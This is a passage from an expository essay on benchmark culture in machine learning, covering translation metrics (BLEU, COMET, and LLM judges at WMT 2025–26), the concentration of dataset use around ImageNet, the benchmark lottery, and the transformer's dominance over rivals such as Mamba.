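The most successful replacements for BLEU are machine learning models, and the best known is COMET. Its developers took a multilingual language model and trained it further on ratings that WMT's annotators had given to translations. COMET receives the source sentence, the translation and a reference, and predicts the rating a person would give. A version called CometKiwi works without the reference. A model like this can recognise "stepped down" as a good match for "resigned".

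Learned metrics follow human judgements much more closely than BLEU does on translations like those they were trained on, but they make mistakes that BLEU does not. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, collected nine such problems. On English-to-German test data, a real system averaged 0.84 on COMET's 0-to-1 scale, and a file of empty lines averaged 0.34. When they gave COMET Ukrainian translations instead of Russian ones, the score fell only from 0.85 to 0.80, while fluent but irrelevant Russian sentences scored 0.46.

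In another experiment, Zouhar and colleagues trained a version of COMET on translations labelled with the year of the contest they came from, a period over which ratings had risen. Changing the label on the same translations from 2019 to 2021 then raised their average score from 0.737 to 0.749. The test was artificial, but it shows that a learned metric can rely on features that correlate with quality in its training data but have nothing to do with the translation.

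Researchers also carried old reporting habits over to the new metric. COMET has many versions, and their scores are not comparable. Zouhar and colleagues checked 417 papers and found 50 that reported a COMET score without naming the version.

Authors were slow to adopt learned metrics. Cavalin and colleagues looked at 345 ACL and EMNLP papers from 2020 to 2023 that evaluated translation systems. BLEU appeared in 341 of them (98.8 per cent) and COMET in 36 (10.4 per cent). Fewer than a quarter used any learned metric. There seems to be no comparable count for later years.

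### When systems train on the metric

The 2025 WMT contests tested what happens when developers optimise for the new metrics. Teams submitted 36 translation systems, and the organisers added 24 more, mainly large language models and online services. Because there were so many, the organisers first ranked them automatically, using three learned metrics and two language models as judges, but not BLEU. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), they warned that this ranking might favour systems that use metrics to choose among their own candidate translations.

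Their concern was justified. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained with a learned metric and a language-model judge as the reward, came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. In the human evaluation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, reaching the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs. Shy-hunyuan-MT still did well, and was the best of the smaller open systems in ten pairs.

Its biggest drop between the two rankings was in translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, where it came first in the automatic ranking but human judges gave it 3.2 points out of 100. They gave 77.0 to GPT-4.1, which the automatic ranking had placed well below it. Kocmi and colleagues report that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language, instead of Egyptian, and metrics that don't take the target language into account would probably fail to detect this.

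The automatic ranking also determined which systems people would evaluate, about 18 for each language pair. Another 19 systems for Egyptian Arabic got no human evaluation and kept their automatic rank as the official result, so a system that wrote good Egyptian Arabic could have gone unnoticed.

Lavie and colleagues ran a separate contest for the metrics, using the same translations. They measured how well each metric agreed with human judges about which of two systems was better, where guessing would give about 0.5. They then repeated the comparison using only systems whose developers were unlikely to have tuned them on a metric:

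| Metric | How it judges | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned on a metric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Large language model, no reference | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| chrF | Shared characters | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| BLEU | Shared words | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| COMET (2022) | Learned from human ratings | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | Learned, no reference | 0.53 | 0.55 |

BLEU beat COMET on the full set, and the two tied on the smaller one. Tuning therefore seems to explain why COMET lost to BLEU. But learned metrics usually beat BLEU in earlier years, and tuning can't explain why COMET didn't do so on the smaller set. The texts were longer and harder than before and covered more languages, and Lavie and colleagues say they need further analysis to understand the result. BLEU's agreement with the judges was 0.15 lower in language pairs with poor references than in those with excellent ones.

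BLEU had an advantage in 2025 partly because developers had stopped optimizing for it. If they started again, its agreement with human judges would probably fall too.

### Whether the field escaped the single score

Researchers now use language models to judge translation quality, a job meant for learned metrics such as COMET. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, argues that the learned metrics no longer track human judgement well. It uses GPT-5.6 Sol to rate how faithful and how fluent each translation is, and averages the two ratings into a final score. This score is better informed than BLEU, but it still reduces translation quality to a single number and relies on a single judge.

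Developers have begun to optimize for language-model judges as well. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write several translations of each passage. Other language models compared these in pairs and voted for the winner. This may well produce better translations, but if a similar model also scores the results, a high score could partly reflect preferences the models share.

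The preferences of language-model judges could matter for style. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that works without references, and offers two explanations for how it ranked the human translations. The judge may score polished work above first drafts, or it may be more lenient toward translations that stay close to the structure of the source, as edited machine output does, than toward freer ones written from scratch. If the second explanation is right, language-model judges would share BLEU's bias against free translation, but for a different reason.

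A closed model also lacks the repeatability that made BLEU attractive, because its maker can change or withdraw it. Open-weight judges could solve this problem. In Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues' *CompactQE*, open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human rankings of systems better than the older learned metrics did.

Machine translation researchers have mostly replaced one kind of score with another. Contests are the exception, because human judgement overrides the automatic ranking there. WMT (2026) also ranks competing metrics by how closely they agree with human scores. Ordinary papers have no human evaluation unless their authors pay for it, and in 2019 and 2020 most relied on BLEU alone.

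For most languages, researchers have fewer metrics to choose from. Cavalin and colleagues point out that learned metrics cover only about a hundred of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. When the WMT organisers ranked systems for Bhojpuri and Maasai in 2025, they relied entirely on a version of chrF because they did not trust their usual metrics.

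## Shared datasets, ImageNet and the concentration of research

BLEU can score any text that has a reference translation, so translation researchers could change their test data and keep their metric. Computer vision researchers depended more on particular datasets because people had to label the images. ImageNet was the most influential of these datasets for most of the 2010s.

Computer scientists led by Fei-Fei Li released ImageNet in 2009. It grew to about 14 million photographs from the web, sorted by paid online workers into more than 20,000 categories. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words, so the English language shaped how the photographs were classified.

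ImageNet's organisers ran a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. In its best-known event, teams trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored them on other photographs whose labels they kept secret, much as DARPA's referee had done with recordings. In 2012 three researchers from Toronto entered a large neural network that made five guesses for each test photograph. All five were wrong for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, and other leading teams soon switched to neural networks. Viswanathan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *DataFinder*, credit the contest with making the neural-network revolution in computer vision possible.

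ImageNet's makers built it for recognising and locating objects in pictures. Researchers went on to use it for other tasks, including image generation, in which a program produces new pictures and researchers score how closely they resemble real photographs. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) cites an audit that found wrong labels on 6 per cent of the photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which many papers use as a test set. Correcting errors like these changed the order of models with similar scores.

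### Measuring how unevenly researchers use datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) counted dataset use across machine learning, using data from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and software recorded which papers used which datasets. In June 2021 the site listed 4,384 datasets. By a conservative count, 3,760 of them had fewer than five uses, while eight had more than 500, including ImageNet and the Penn Treebank.

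The main analysis covers 133 task communities, the groups of researchers who publish on one task, between 2015 and 2020. Koch and colleagues kept only broad tasks with more than 34 papers, and only datasets that someone other than their makers had used. For each community they calculated the Gini coefficient. With n datasets, and x for the number of uses of each one, the formula is:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_j x_j}$$

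Suppose a community has five datasets, which 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4 papers use.

1. Take the difference between each pair of datasets, such as 60 − 20 = 40. The ten differences add up to 252.
2. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 504.
3. Divide by 2 × 5 × 100 = 1,000. The Gini coefficient is 0.504.
4. Multiply by n/(n − 1), here 5/4, to get 0.63.

The last step corrects for small samples. If one of the five datasets accounted for every use, the plain formula would give only 0.8, and the correction raises this to 1.

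The median community had a corrected Gini of 0.60 in 2020, so the invented community is slightly more concentrated than a typical real one. Using a statistical model that held the size and age of each community constant, Koch and colleagues also estimated that the Gini rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

They describe this as concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets", but a Gini can also rise when researchers start using more datasets. Suppose five new datasets appear in the invented community and one paper uses each:

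| Uses of each dataset | Share of the top dataset | Corrected Gini | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60, 20, 10, 6, 4 | 60% | 0.63 | 1.16 |
| 60, 20, 10, 6, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 57% | 0.77 | 1.37 |

In the example, the top dataset loses a little of its share and the number of datasets doubles, yet the Gini rises by more than 0.113. Entropy, which Joshi and colleagues used to measure attention to languages, instead indicates that attention has become more even. Koch and colleagues checked their result with normalized entropy, which is entropy divided by the highest value possible for that number of datasets. Normalized entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.59 in the example, so it is sensitive to rarely used datasets, as the Gini is.

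The finding is therefore reliable evidence of inequality between datasets, but it doesn't show whether researchers were abandoning datasets or producing new ones that few others took up. Koch and colleagues' other results favour the second explanation, since they found that communities made many new datasets but used them less than the old ones.

Papers With Code is also incomplete. Koch and colleagues found that it held 58.9 per cent of the papers from ten leading conferences, and that these had received 89.3 per cent of the citations. Coverage rose from 38.9 per cent for 2015 to 68.8 per cent for 2020, so the early and late years are not fully comparable.

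### Borrowed datasets

Each dataset has a task it was made for, and Koch and colleagues recorded how often researchers on other tasks used it. The figures are medians across communities:

| | All 133 tasks | Computer vision | Language | General methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of use that went to borrowed datasets | 57.8% | 71.9% | 27.4% | 74.1% |
| Share of the datasets in use that were made for the task | 62.5% | 53.3% | 76.0% | 52.6% |

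Papers in the typical task community mostly used datasets made for other tasks, even though most of the datasets in use were made for the community's own task. Image generation is an extreme case, with only 7.49 per cent of its papers using datasets made for that task. FFHQ, a collection of face images, is the only one of its most popular datasets that was designed for image generation.

Borrowing datasets from other tasks can limit what researchers measure. ImageNet gives each photograph a category but no description, so it cannot be used to test whether a program draws what a sentence describes. But borrowing also saves researchers from labeling the same data twice. Koch and colleagues do not condemn the practice, and say that sharing datasets between tasks has been central to the field's progress. Their data also combine two kinds of borrowing, since some researchers add new labels to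 suit their own task and others use the dataset unchanged.

Twelve institutions, mostly Western, introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of about 43,000 recorded uses. Under looser rules for what counted as a use, more than half involved datasets from just nine institutions: Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, the Max Planck institutes, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Koch and colleagues argue that such institutions can shape the field's agenda, but say that proving this was beyond their study.

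Some of the inequality between institutions follows from the inequality between datasets. If eight datasets dominate, at most about eight institutions can be behind them, even if each dataset became dominant by luck. In the looser count, the Gini coefficient for 2020 was 0.86 across datasets and 0.80 across institutions, so institutions were, if anything, slightly less unequal.

Who makes the data matters more in face recognition, because police use the technology and a flaw in one popular dataset can affect people who have never heard of it. Researchers in the field relied on eight main datasets. Companies, the American military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of them, which accounted for about a third of the uses. The makers of two, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M, later withdrew them, the second after a privacy dispute. Koch and colleagues add that many of the eight contain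 significant racial and gender biases.

### Why language research looked different

Communities in language research borrowed fewer datasets, made more of their own, and became concentrated more slowly than the others. This suggests that benchmark culture doesn't narrow every field in the same way, because language research also relied heavily on standard tests and metrics. Most of its papers tested only on English, and nearly all of its translation papers reported BLEU.

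Koch and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that language communities were larger, with a median of 76 dataset uses against 55, and a larger group may be better able to sustain its own data. But within language research they found only a weak link between a community's size and its habits, which could easily be due to chance. The second is that text is easier to collect and label than pictures or video. This seems more plausible, and it fits the idea that researchers stay with a default largely because switching is too difficult.

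The slower rise in language research is the least certain of these results. The gap between language research and the rest was significant in every model fitted to the 133 communities, but the direction of the language trend varied between models. When Koch and colleagues added smaller communities, bringing the total to 269, the gap was no longer significant. The rate of borrowing was still lower in language research, with a median of 40 per cent against 69.7 per cent overall.

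Research can also be spread evenly across datasets, giving a low Gini coefficient, and still cover few languages. For example, a researcher could choose among dozens of question-answering datasets and find that nearly all of them were in English.

### Earlier and later counts

Complaints about standard datasets are older than ImageNet. The files that David Aha put online in the 1980s grew into the UCI archive, a collection of mostly small datasets kept at the University of California, Irvine. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of the 148 that included experiments, 55 used UCI data, 57 used synthetic data (generated by researchers), and 34 used only these two kinds of data. Only one interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from.

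Two popular UCI datasets contain measurements of iris flowers and descriptions of mushrooms. Wagstaff, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote that many researchers had tried to classify irises and mushrooms more accurately, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. An accuracy of 80 per cent might be enough for irises, but someone deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat would want 99 per cent or more. Wagstaff also reported, from informal conversations, that ready-made data left young researchers with little practice in formulating problems.

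Later discoveries about the archive support the criticism. One of its datasets, from 1994, describes customers of a German bank. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how the statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the dataset's origins and found that the documentation had mixed up or misdescribed the values of eight variables. For example, code 2 for housing meant that a customer rented, but the documentation listed it as owning. A corrected version appeared in 2019. The errors make little difference to accuracy, because a program can learn from the codes whatever their labels. Researchers in the field reported accuracy and seldom interpreted their results, so they had little chance of noticing.

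Careless copying left several versions of the iris data in circulation, with different measurements for a few flowers. Scores from different papers were therefore not necessarily comparable, even though comparability is the main argument for sharing data.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used later data from Papers With Code to follow 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. Only 51 per cent had results from at least three different dates. The most popular 5 per cent of vision datasets had as many papers as all other vision datasets combined, and the same was true of the most popular 10 per cent of language datasets.

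Those figures include old datasets, which have had more time to collect papers. When Ott and colleagues looked only at datasets with first results in 2018, the top 21 per cent in vision and the top 22 per cent in language had as many papers as the rest combined. The two fields are almost equally concentrated on this measure, so much of the difference between them in the full figures may come from a few old vision datasets such as ImageNet.

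They also studied saturation, the point at which scores are so close to the ceiling that a benchmark can no longer separate good methods from better ones. They sorted 1,079 score histories by shape, leaving out benchmarks with too few records to have one:

| Shape of the history | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Steady improvement | 460 |
| Early gains, then almost none | 378 |
| Long stagnation, then a sudden jump | 241 |

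If a community concentrates on a benchmark from the second group, its researchers compete over tiny differences in scores. The third group suggests that it can be worth continuing to work on a benchmark that looks finished, since a better method may still raise the scores.

To see what makes a dataset popular, Ott and colleagues compared 20 of the most used datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least used:

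- Leaderboards, which are public rankings of scores, came with 35 per cent of the popular datasets and none of the unpopular ones.
- Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, against a fifth of the others.
- Popular datasets served a median of two tasks, and unpopular ones served one.
- Contests made no clear difference. They had launched 10 per cent of the popular datasets and 15 per cent of the unpopular ones.

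The ImageNet contest may therefore be a poor guide to how datasets usually become popular. The sample is small, though, and popularity may lead to a dataset's use on more tasks rather than result from it, because researchers are more likely to try a well-known dataset on a new task.

None of these counts can show that good questions went unasked, but Ott and colleagues mention an earlier study of theirs that comes closer because it used a list of needs from outside the field. They compared the tasks that clinicians said they wanted AI to take over with the available medical benchmarks. Some of the most urgent requests, including help with documentation and administrative work, had no benchmark. The cause is uncertain, since researchers may have avoided these tasks because hospital records are private.

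Ott and colleagues also estimated how many record results Papers With Code includes. They sampled 365 papers that cite benchmark datasets, found 14 with record results, and estimated from these that the website held about a third of all such results. With only 14 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths.

Viswanathan and colleagues instead used software to search the text of papers for datasets. In each of four fields (language, vision, robotics and general machine learning), more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most popular datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers that used a public dataset used KITTI, a set of recordings made from a moving car. The count leaves out papers that tested a physical robot and used no public dataset.

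### The benchmark lottery

Dehghani and colleagues argue that a method's success depends partly on which tasks a community happens to have adopted. They call this the benchmark lottery. One of their examples is Long Range Arena, a set of tasks for models that handle long inputs. It ranks eleven models by their combined results. Dehghani and colleagues recalculated the ranking with different tasks and used letters for the models:

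| Tasks counted | First | Second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | B | T |
| Without the path-finding task | T | B |
| Without the task on nested lists | S | P |
| Without the text-matching task | B | T |
| Image classification only | S | P |
| Nested lists only | R | Z |

Model S would have a state-of-the-art result if the benchmark left out nested lists, but it does not rank in the top three on the full benchmark.

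They repeated the exercise with SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and 55 models. The 70 possible choices of four tasks produced six different winners. Since only six of the 55 models ever came first, the choice of tasks mostly decided between models that were already strong. This matters a great deal to researchers whose paper depends on coming first, but less to the progress of the field.

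These results can be consistent with the evidence that gains on ImageNet carry over to a different collection of pictures, because that evidence comes from changing the pictures and keeping the task, while Dehghani and colleagues changed the tasks. A ranking on ImageNet may be a good guide to how well models recognise other objects in photographs but a poor guide to how well they judge distances. Their results on a set of 19 image tasks support this reading. They compared rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The ranking on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, and on some tasks the correlation was negative.

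A more serious possibility is that the choice of tasks favours a whole family of methods. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, was supposed to test general language understanding, but seven of its eight tasks ask a model to compare two or more pieces of text. This biases it towards models that can relate every word in one piece to every word in another, as transformers do. Dehghani and colleagues found that every paper with more than 500 citations that proposed an improvement to pretrained language models had used GLUE. They suggest that other, equally reasonable tasks might have encouraged other architectures, but nobody has tested this.

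Dehghani and colleagues also describe how a benchmark becomes compulsory. Reviewers ask researchers why they did not test on a particular dataset, and researchers learn to make safe choices. BLEU's critics made a similar point about reviewers, and neither group counts how often such requests occur.

Letting researchers choose their own tests also causes problems. Those who work on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, have more freedom to do this. Dehghani and colleagues warn that researchers can then pick the tests that suit their method, and call this rigging the lottery. A compulsory benchmark may also favour the wrong method, but not because the method's inventors chose the test.

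### Rewarding new datasets

If researchers concentrate on old datasets partly because making new ones earns little credit, then giving that work more credit should spread their attention more widely. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, began a rough test of this in 2021 by adding a separate track for papers about datasets and benchmarks. In a paper at the conference that year, Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted that it would be enough. They also wanted funding for people at poorer institutions to make datasets.

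Submissions to the track roughly doubled in two years, from 987 in 2023 to 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The track accepted 322 papers in 2023, about a third of submissions, and 460 in 2024, about a quarter. The 2024 rate was almost the same as the main track's, so a dataset paper was no longer an easier route into the conference.

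Growth in the datasets track has slowed since then. Its submissions rose by 10 per cent in 2025, while main-track submissions rose by 38 per cent, from 15,671 to 21,575, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The datasets track received about 12 submissions for every 100 in the main track in 2024, and about 9 in 2025.

The track has encouraged people to make datasets, and 84 per cent of the papers it accepted in 2025 introduced new ones. But Koch and colleagues found that in 2020 communities were already making most of their own datasets while using other people's. Rewarding people for making datasets adds to a supply that was already plentiful, and researchers still have the same reasons to test on the one their reviewers know. The new datasets could even raise the Gini, as the five extra datasets did in the invented community,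 without any researcher relying more on the old favourites.

The organisers' rules may have done more to encourage reuse than the prestige of publication. Since 2025 authors have had to put their data in a lasting public repository with a machine-readable description. More than 80 per cent of the accepted papers used one of a few large platforms, such as Hugging Face and Kaggle. This makes an unfamiliar dataset easier to try. Even so, 11 per cent of the reviewers who answered a survey had judged the paper without looking at the data directly.

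Researchers may also overlook datasets because they don't know about them. Viswanathan and colleagues built a search program that suggests datasets based on a description of a research idea. On average, its first five suggestions included 31 per cent of the datasets that the researchers had used, against 12 per cent for a standard text search. But its creators trained the program on researchers' past choices, so it may have learned to recommend datasets that were already popular.

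Studies of dataset use after 2020 have to account for large changes in research topics. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, used a language model to extract the topics, methods and datasets from 104,482 papers presented at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Work on reasoning, safety and AI agents grew quickly, while machine translation levelled off or declined. New topics need new tests, so researchers must have moved away from some of the datasets that dominated in 2020. They may still be concentrated on a few datasets, because a new topic can settle on a default within a few years, as research on coding agents did with SWE-bench.

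The database could be used to extend Koch and colleagues' calculation to 2025, but results for the early years would need careful interpretation. It holds 264 papers from the main machine learning conferences for 2020 and 4,703 for 2021, a jump that reflects which papers the team collected. A Gini coefficient calculated for each year would change between 2020 and 2021 even if no researcher had changed datasets.

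For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track Evaluations & Datasets and widened it to include studies of evaluation itself. Researchers may now submit audits of existing benchmarks, negative results and studies of benchmark saturation, without having to beat a baseline. This gives them some credit for examining old datasets, work that used to be hard to publish, as well as for making new ones.

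The organisers still have no agreed way to judge whether a dataset has been useful. In their review of 2025, they suggested that future papers might include a section on "demonstrated impact". This could discourage datasets that nobody needs. But depending on how reviewers read the section, it could also favour topics that are already popular, because a new dataset for a neglected problem has few users at submission.

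## The transformer as the standard architecture

Papers that use the same dataset can still test very different models, but since about 2018 most have also used the same model design, the transformer. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017 to translate between languages, and it has since become the standard architecture for text, images and sound.

### What a transformer does

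A transformer represents each word of a text as a list of numbers and then adjusts each list in the light of the other words. The step that does most of this is attention. Take the sentence "Ana put the cake in the oven because it was raw". To update its numbers for "it", the network computes a relevance score for each word, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the words' numbers in those proportions. With s for a word's score, its weight is:

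$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If "cake" scores 3, "oven" scores 1 and "Ana" scores 0, and the other words are ignored, the weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the new numbers for "it" come mostly from "cake". The network learns from examples how to score words. It computes several sets of weights at once and repeats the process through dozens of layers. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability to every possible next word.

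Earlier translation networks, such as the LSTM, processed one word at a time, so a computer had to finish one word before starting the next. A transformer can process all the words of a training sentence together, and nearly all its computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do very fast. Its drawback is that it compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons.

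The 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* presented the kind of evidence the field expected. The transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips. Within a year or so, researchers were training transformers on large collections of text and then fine-tuning them for other language tasks. In 2020 a Google team cut photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and fed them to a transformer as if they were words. Speech researchers did much the same with short slices of sound.

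*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) reports that by 2022 transformers held the top five places for accuracy on ImageNet and led the rankings in speech recognition and object detection. It describes this as a second wave of unification, after the rise of deep learning, in which one kind of neural network displaced most others.

### What keeps the default in place

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades because ordinary processors were too slow to train large ones, even though researchers knew how to train networks of several layers by the 1980s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same with a handful of graphics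 chips, which were designed for video games.

Capsule networks were less lucky with the available hardware. They were meant to track how the parts of an object fit together, and they relied on operations other than matrix multiplication. They ran tolerably on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that everyone used for deep learning. By Hooker's account, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so few people with an unusual idea can have hardware made to suit it.

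Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, has said that it was designed for the hardware of the time, in remarks collected in Buteau's *Lessons from Llion Jones*. Choosing a design because it runs fast is ordinary engineering, so "lottery" is not quite the right word for the transformer's origin. The word fits better afterwards, when chip makers tune their products to the winning design. Alex Smola, interviewed in 2023 for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, said that a replacement would have to beat the transformer by a wide margin, or beat it somewhat while using the same chip features. He guessed that this would take five to ten years. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) calls the effect double-edged, since concentrating on what current machines do well also speeds up progress. Algorithms can also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers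 to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them.

Rival architectures face a training cost as well as the problem with chips. The student with the film reviews downloaded a ready-trained model, and most such models are transformers. Anyone who wants to test a new architecture on the same task has to pay for the initial training.

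The baselines are also very well tuned. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite a 2022 study that added design improvements from vision transformers to a convolutional network, the older standard for images. The updated network was competitive again on large image datasets, so some of the transformer's lead in vision had come from the amount of work people had put into it.

The last reason is that transformers improve predictably with size. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, fell along a smooth curve as they added computing power. Ten times the computing power cut the loss by about 11 per cent. A company can therefore estimate how much better a larger transformer will perform before paying for it, which it can't do with an untried architecture. The same team found evidence of the transformer's merit: LSTMs predicted words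 near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words. The smooth curve is also evidence of merit, because it is hard to achieve. Beren (2026) points out in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that it requires data with a nearly continuous range of harder and rarer patterns, an architecture that stays numerically stable, and a training method that keeps working, and that many methods fail.

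### A rival: state space models

State space models show what a challenger has to go through. Like the LSTM, they read a text in order and carry a summary forward, called the state. In the simplest version, with x for the current word, h for the state and y for the output:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t \qquad y_t = C\,h_t$$

A, B and C are tables of numbers that the model learns. A determines how much of the old summary survives, and B determines what the new word adds. The summary never grows, so the ten-thousandth word takes no more work than the tenth, whereas a transformer has to compare the ten-thousandth word with every word before it.

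In 2021 Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré published S4, a state space model that did extremely well on Long Range Arena, the benchmark whose rankings Dehghani and colleagues recalculated. It solved a long version of the path-finding task on which earlier models had done no better than guessing. S4 performed much less well on language, because A, B and C were the same for every word. In December 2023 Gu and Tri Dao released Mamba, in which the current word affects these tables, so the model can store a name and ignore filler words. They reported that a Mamba model with about 3 billion parameters predicted text as well as transformers twice its size.

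Gu and Dao had to write their own low-level code to make Mamba run fast on graphics chips. Their largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, while companies had been training transformers with more than 100 billion for three years. Their experiments left open whether Mamba's good results at small sizes would hold for larger models.

ICLR, one of the three leading machine learning conferences, rejected Mamba in early 2024, although most of the reviewers had scored it favourably. The reasons given included its lack of results on Long Range Arena and its reliance on next-word prediction as a measure. Long Range Arena served here as a compulsory benchmark of the sort Dehghani and colleagues describe, even though the Mamba researchers had moved on to language. The rejection seems to have done little damage, since other researchers were already building on Mamba and a new conference on language modelling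 gave it an award later that year.

Dao and Gu released the next version, Mamba-2, in May 2024. They restricted the form of A so that the model could do most of its work through large matrix multiplications, which the chips were designed for, and training became several times faster.

A fixed-size summary has to leave things out, which makes pure state space models worse at looking up an exact detail from much earlier in a text. Several companies have therefore combined the two designs:

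- Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in March 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. AI21 reported that a pure Mamba model sometimes failed to copy the answer format shown in its prompt, and that adding attention fixed this.
- Qwen3-Next, from Alibaba in September 2025, uses ordinary attention in a quarter of its layers. The others use a cheaper relative of attention that also keeps a fixed-size state.
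- IBM's Granite 4.0, from October 2025, has some models with nine Mamba-2 layers for each transformer layer.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used a form of attention that needs less computation in most layers of its early 2025 models, but returned to full attention that October. One of its researchers explained that the lighter design had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks but fell short on long chains of reasoning once the model was large. The software for it was also less mature. The weaker reasoning is a matter of merit, while the immature software is part of the hardware lottery, and a developer facing both problems has little reason to work out which matters more.

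As of 2026, state space models are an established component of model designs but have not replaced the transformer. In September, Sakana AI (2026), a Tokyo laboratory that Jones helped to found, still described the current approach as scaling up the transformer. The makers of the strongest closed models publish little about their designs, so outsiders can't tell how much they use Mamba or related architectures.

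Some critics make stronger claims. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* argues that theorems have proved a limit on what transformers can do, and cites a result by Kalai and Vempala that any calibrated language model must make up some facts. But that theorem holds for any architecture, so it is no reason to prefer an alternative such as Mamba. Dubach also cites GPT-4's poor score on three-digit multiplication, which is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

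Mamba went from a paper to a commercial model in under four months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field is locked in to the transformer. But Mamba succeeded by becoming better suited to existing chips, and ideas that can't be adapted in this way have fared worse. Fishman and Hancox-Li mention spiking networks, in which artificial neurons respond only when their inputs change, as neurons in the brain do. Researchers proposed them as an alternative in the 1990s, and they use far less energy, but they are awkward to run on standard hardware and have never been widely adopted.

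### Kitcher's ten researchers

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how many people should work on the less promising of two methods. He imagined chemists who could look for the structure of an important molecule in either of two ways, and argued that a community can do better if some of its members choose the method that looks worse.

Suppose ten researchers can work on method A or method B, and each extra person helps less than the one before. With n people on a method, its chances of success are:

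$$P_A(n) = 0.6\,(1 - 0.5^n) \qquad P_B(n) = 0.4\,(1 - 0.5^n)$$

Method A is better than B for any given number of people. If all ten work on A, the chance of success is 0.60, and the tenth person adds almost nothing to it. If five work on each, A succeeds with probability 0.58 and B with probability 0.39. If the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is then 1 − (0.42 × 0.61), or 0.74.

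Each researcher would be reasonable to choose A, so it may seem that somebody has to order people onto B. Kitcher's answer was that ambition can do the job. Suppose that a successful method earns one prize, which the people who worked on it share equally:

| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one works | Expected share, A | Expected share, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.060 | – |
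| 9 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.075 | 0.150 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.74 | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.098 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.116 | 0.078 |

With everyone on A, a person who leaves for B more than triples their expected share, from 0.060 to 0.200. People keep leaving until six are on A and four on B, when nobody gains by moving. With these numbers that is also the best split for the community, by a hair. (If both methods can work but there is only one prize between them, people settle at seven and three, which is nearly as good.)

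This extension of Kitcher's argument to machine learning is not his own. In a field with benchmarks, researchers also earn credit for each gain in the score, long before anyone makes a discovery. Suppose that over the life of the project each person on A can expect to publish five papers reporting such gains, and each person on B only one, because B's early scores don't beat A's. The credit on A then shrinks little as more people join, since each of them still gets five papers. Anyone who moves to B gives up four papers, and the prize for success must make up for them. The first person will move only if the whole prize is worth about 29 papers. The third needs a prize worth about 95, and the fourth about 460.

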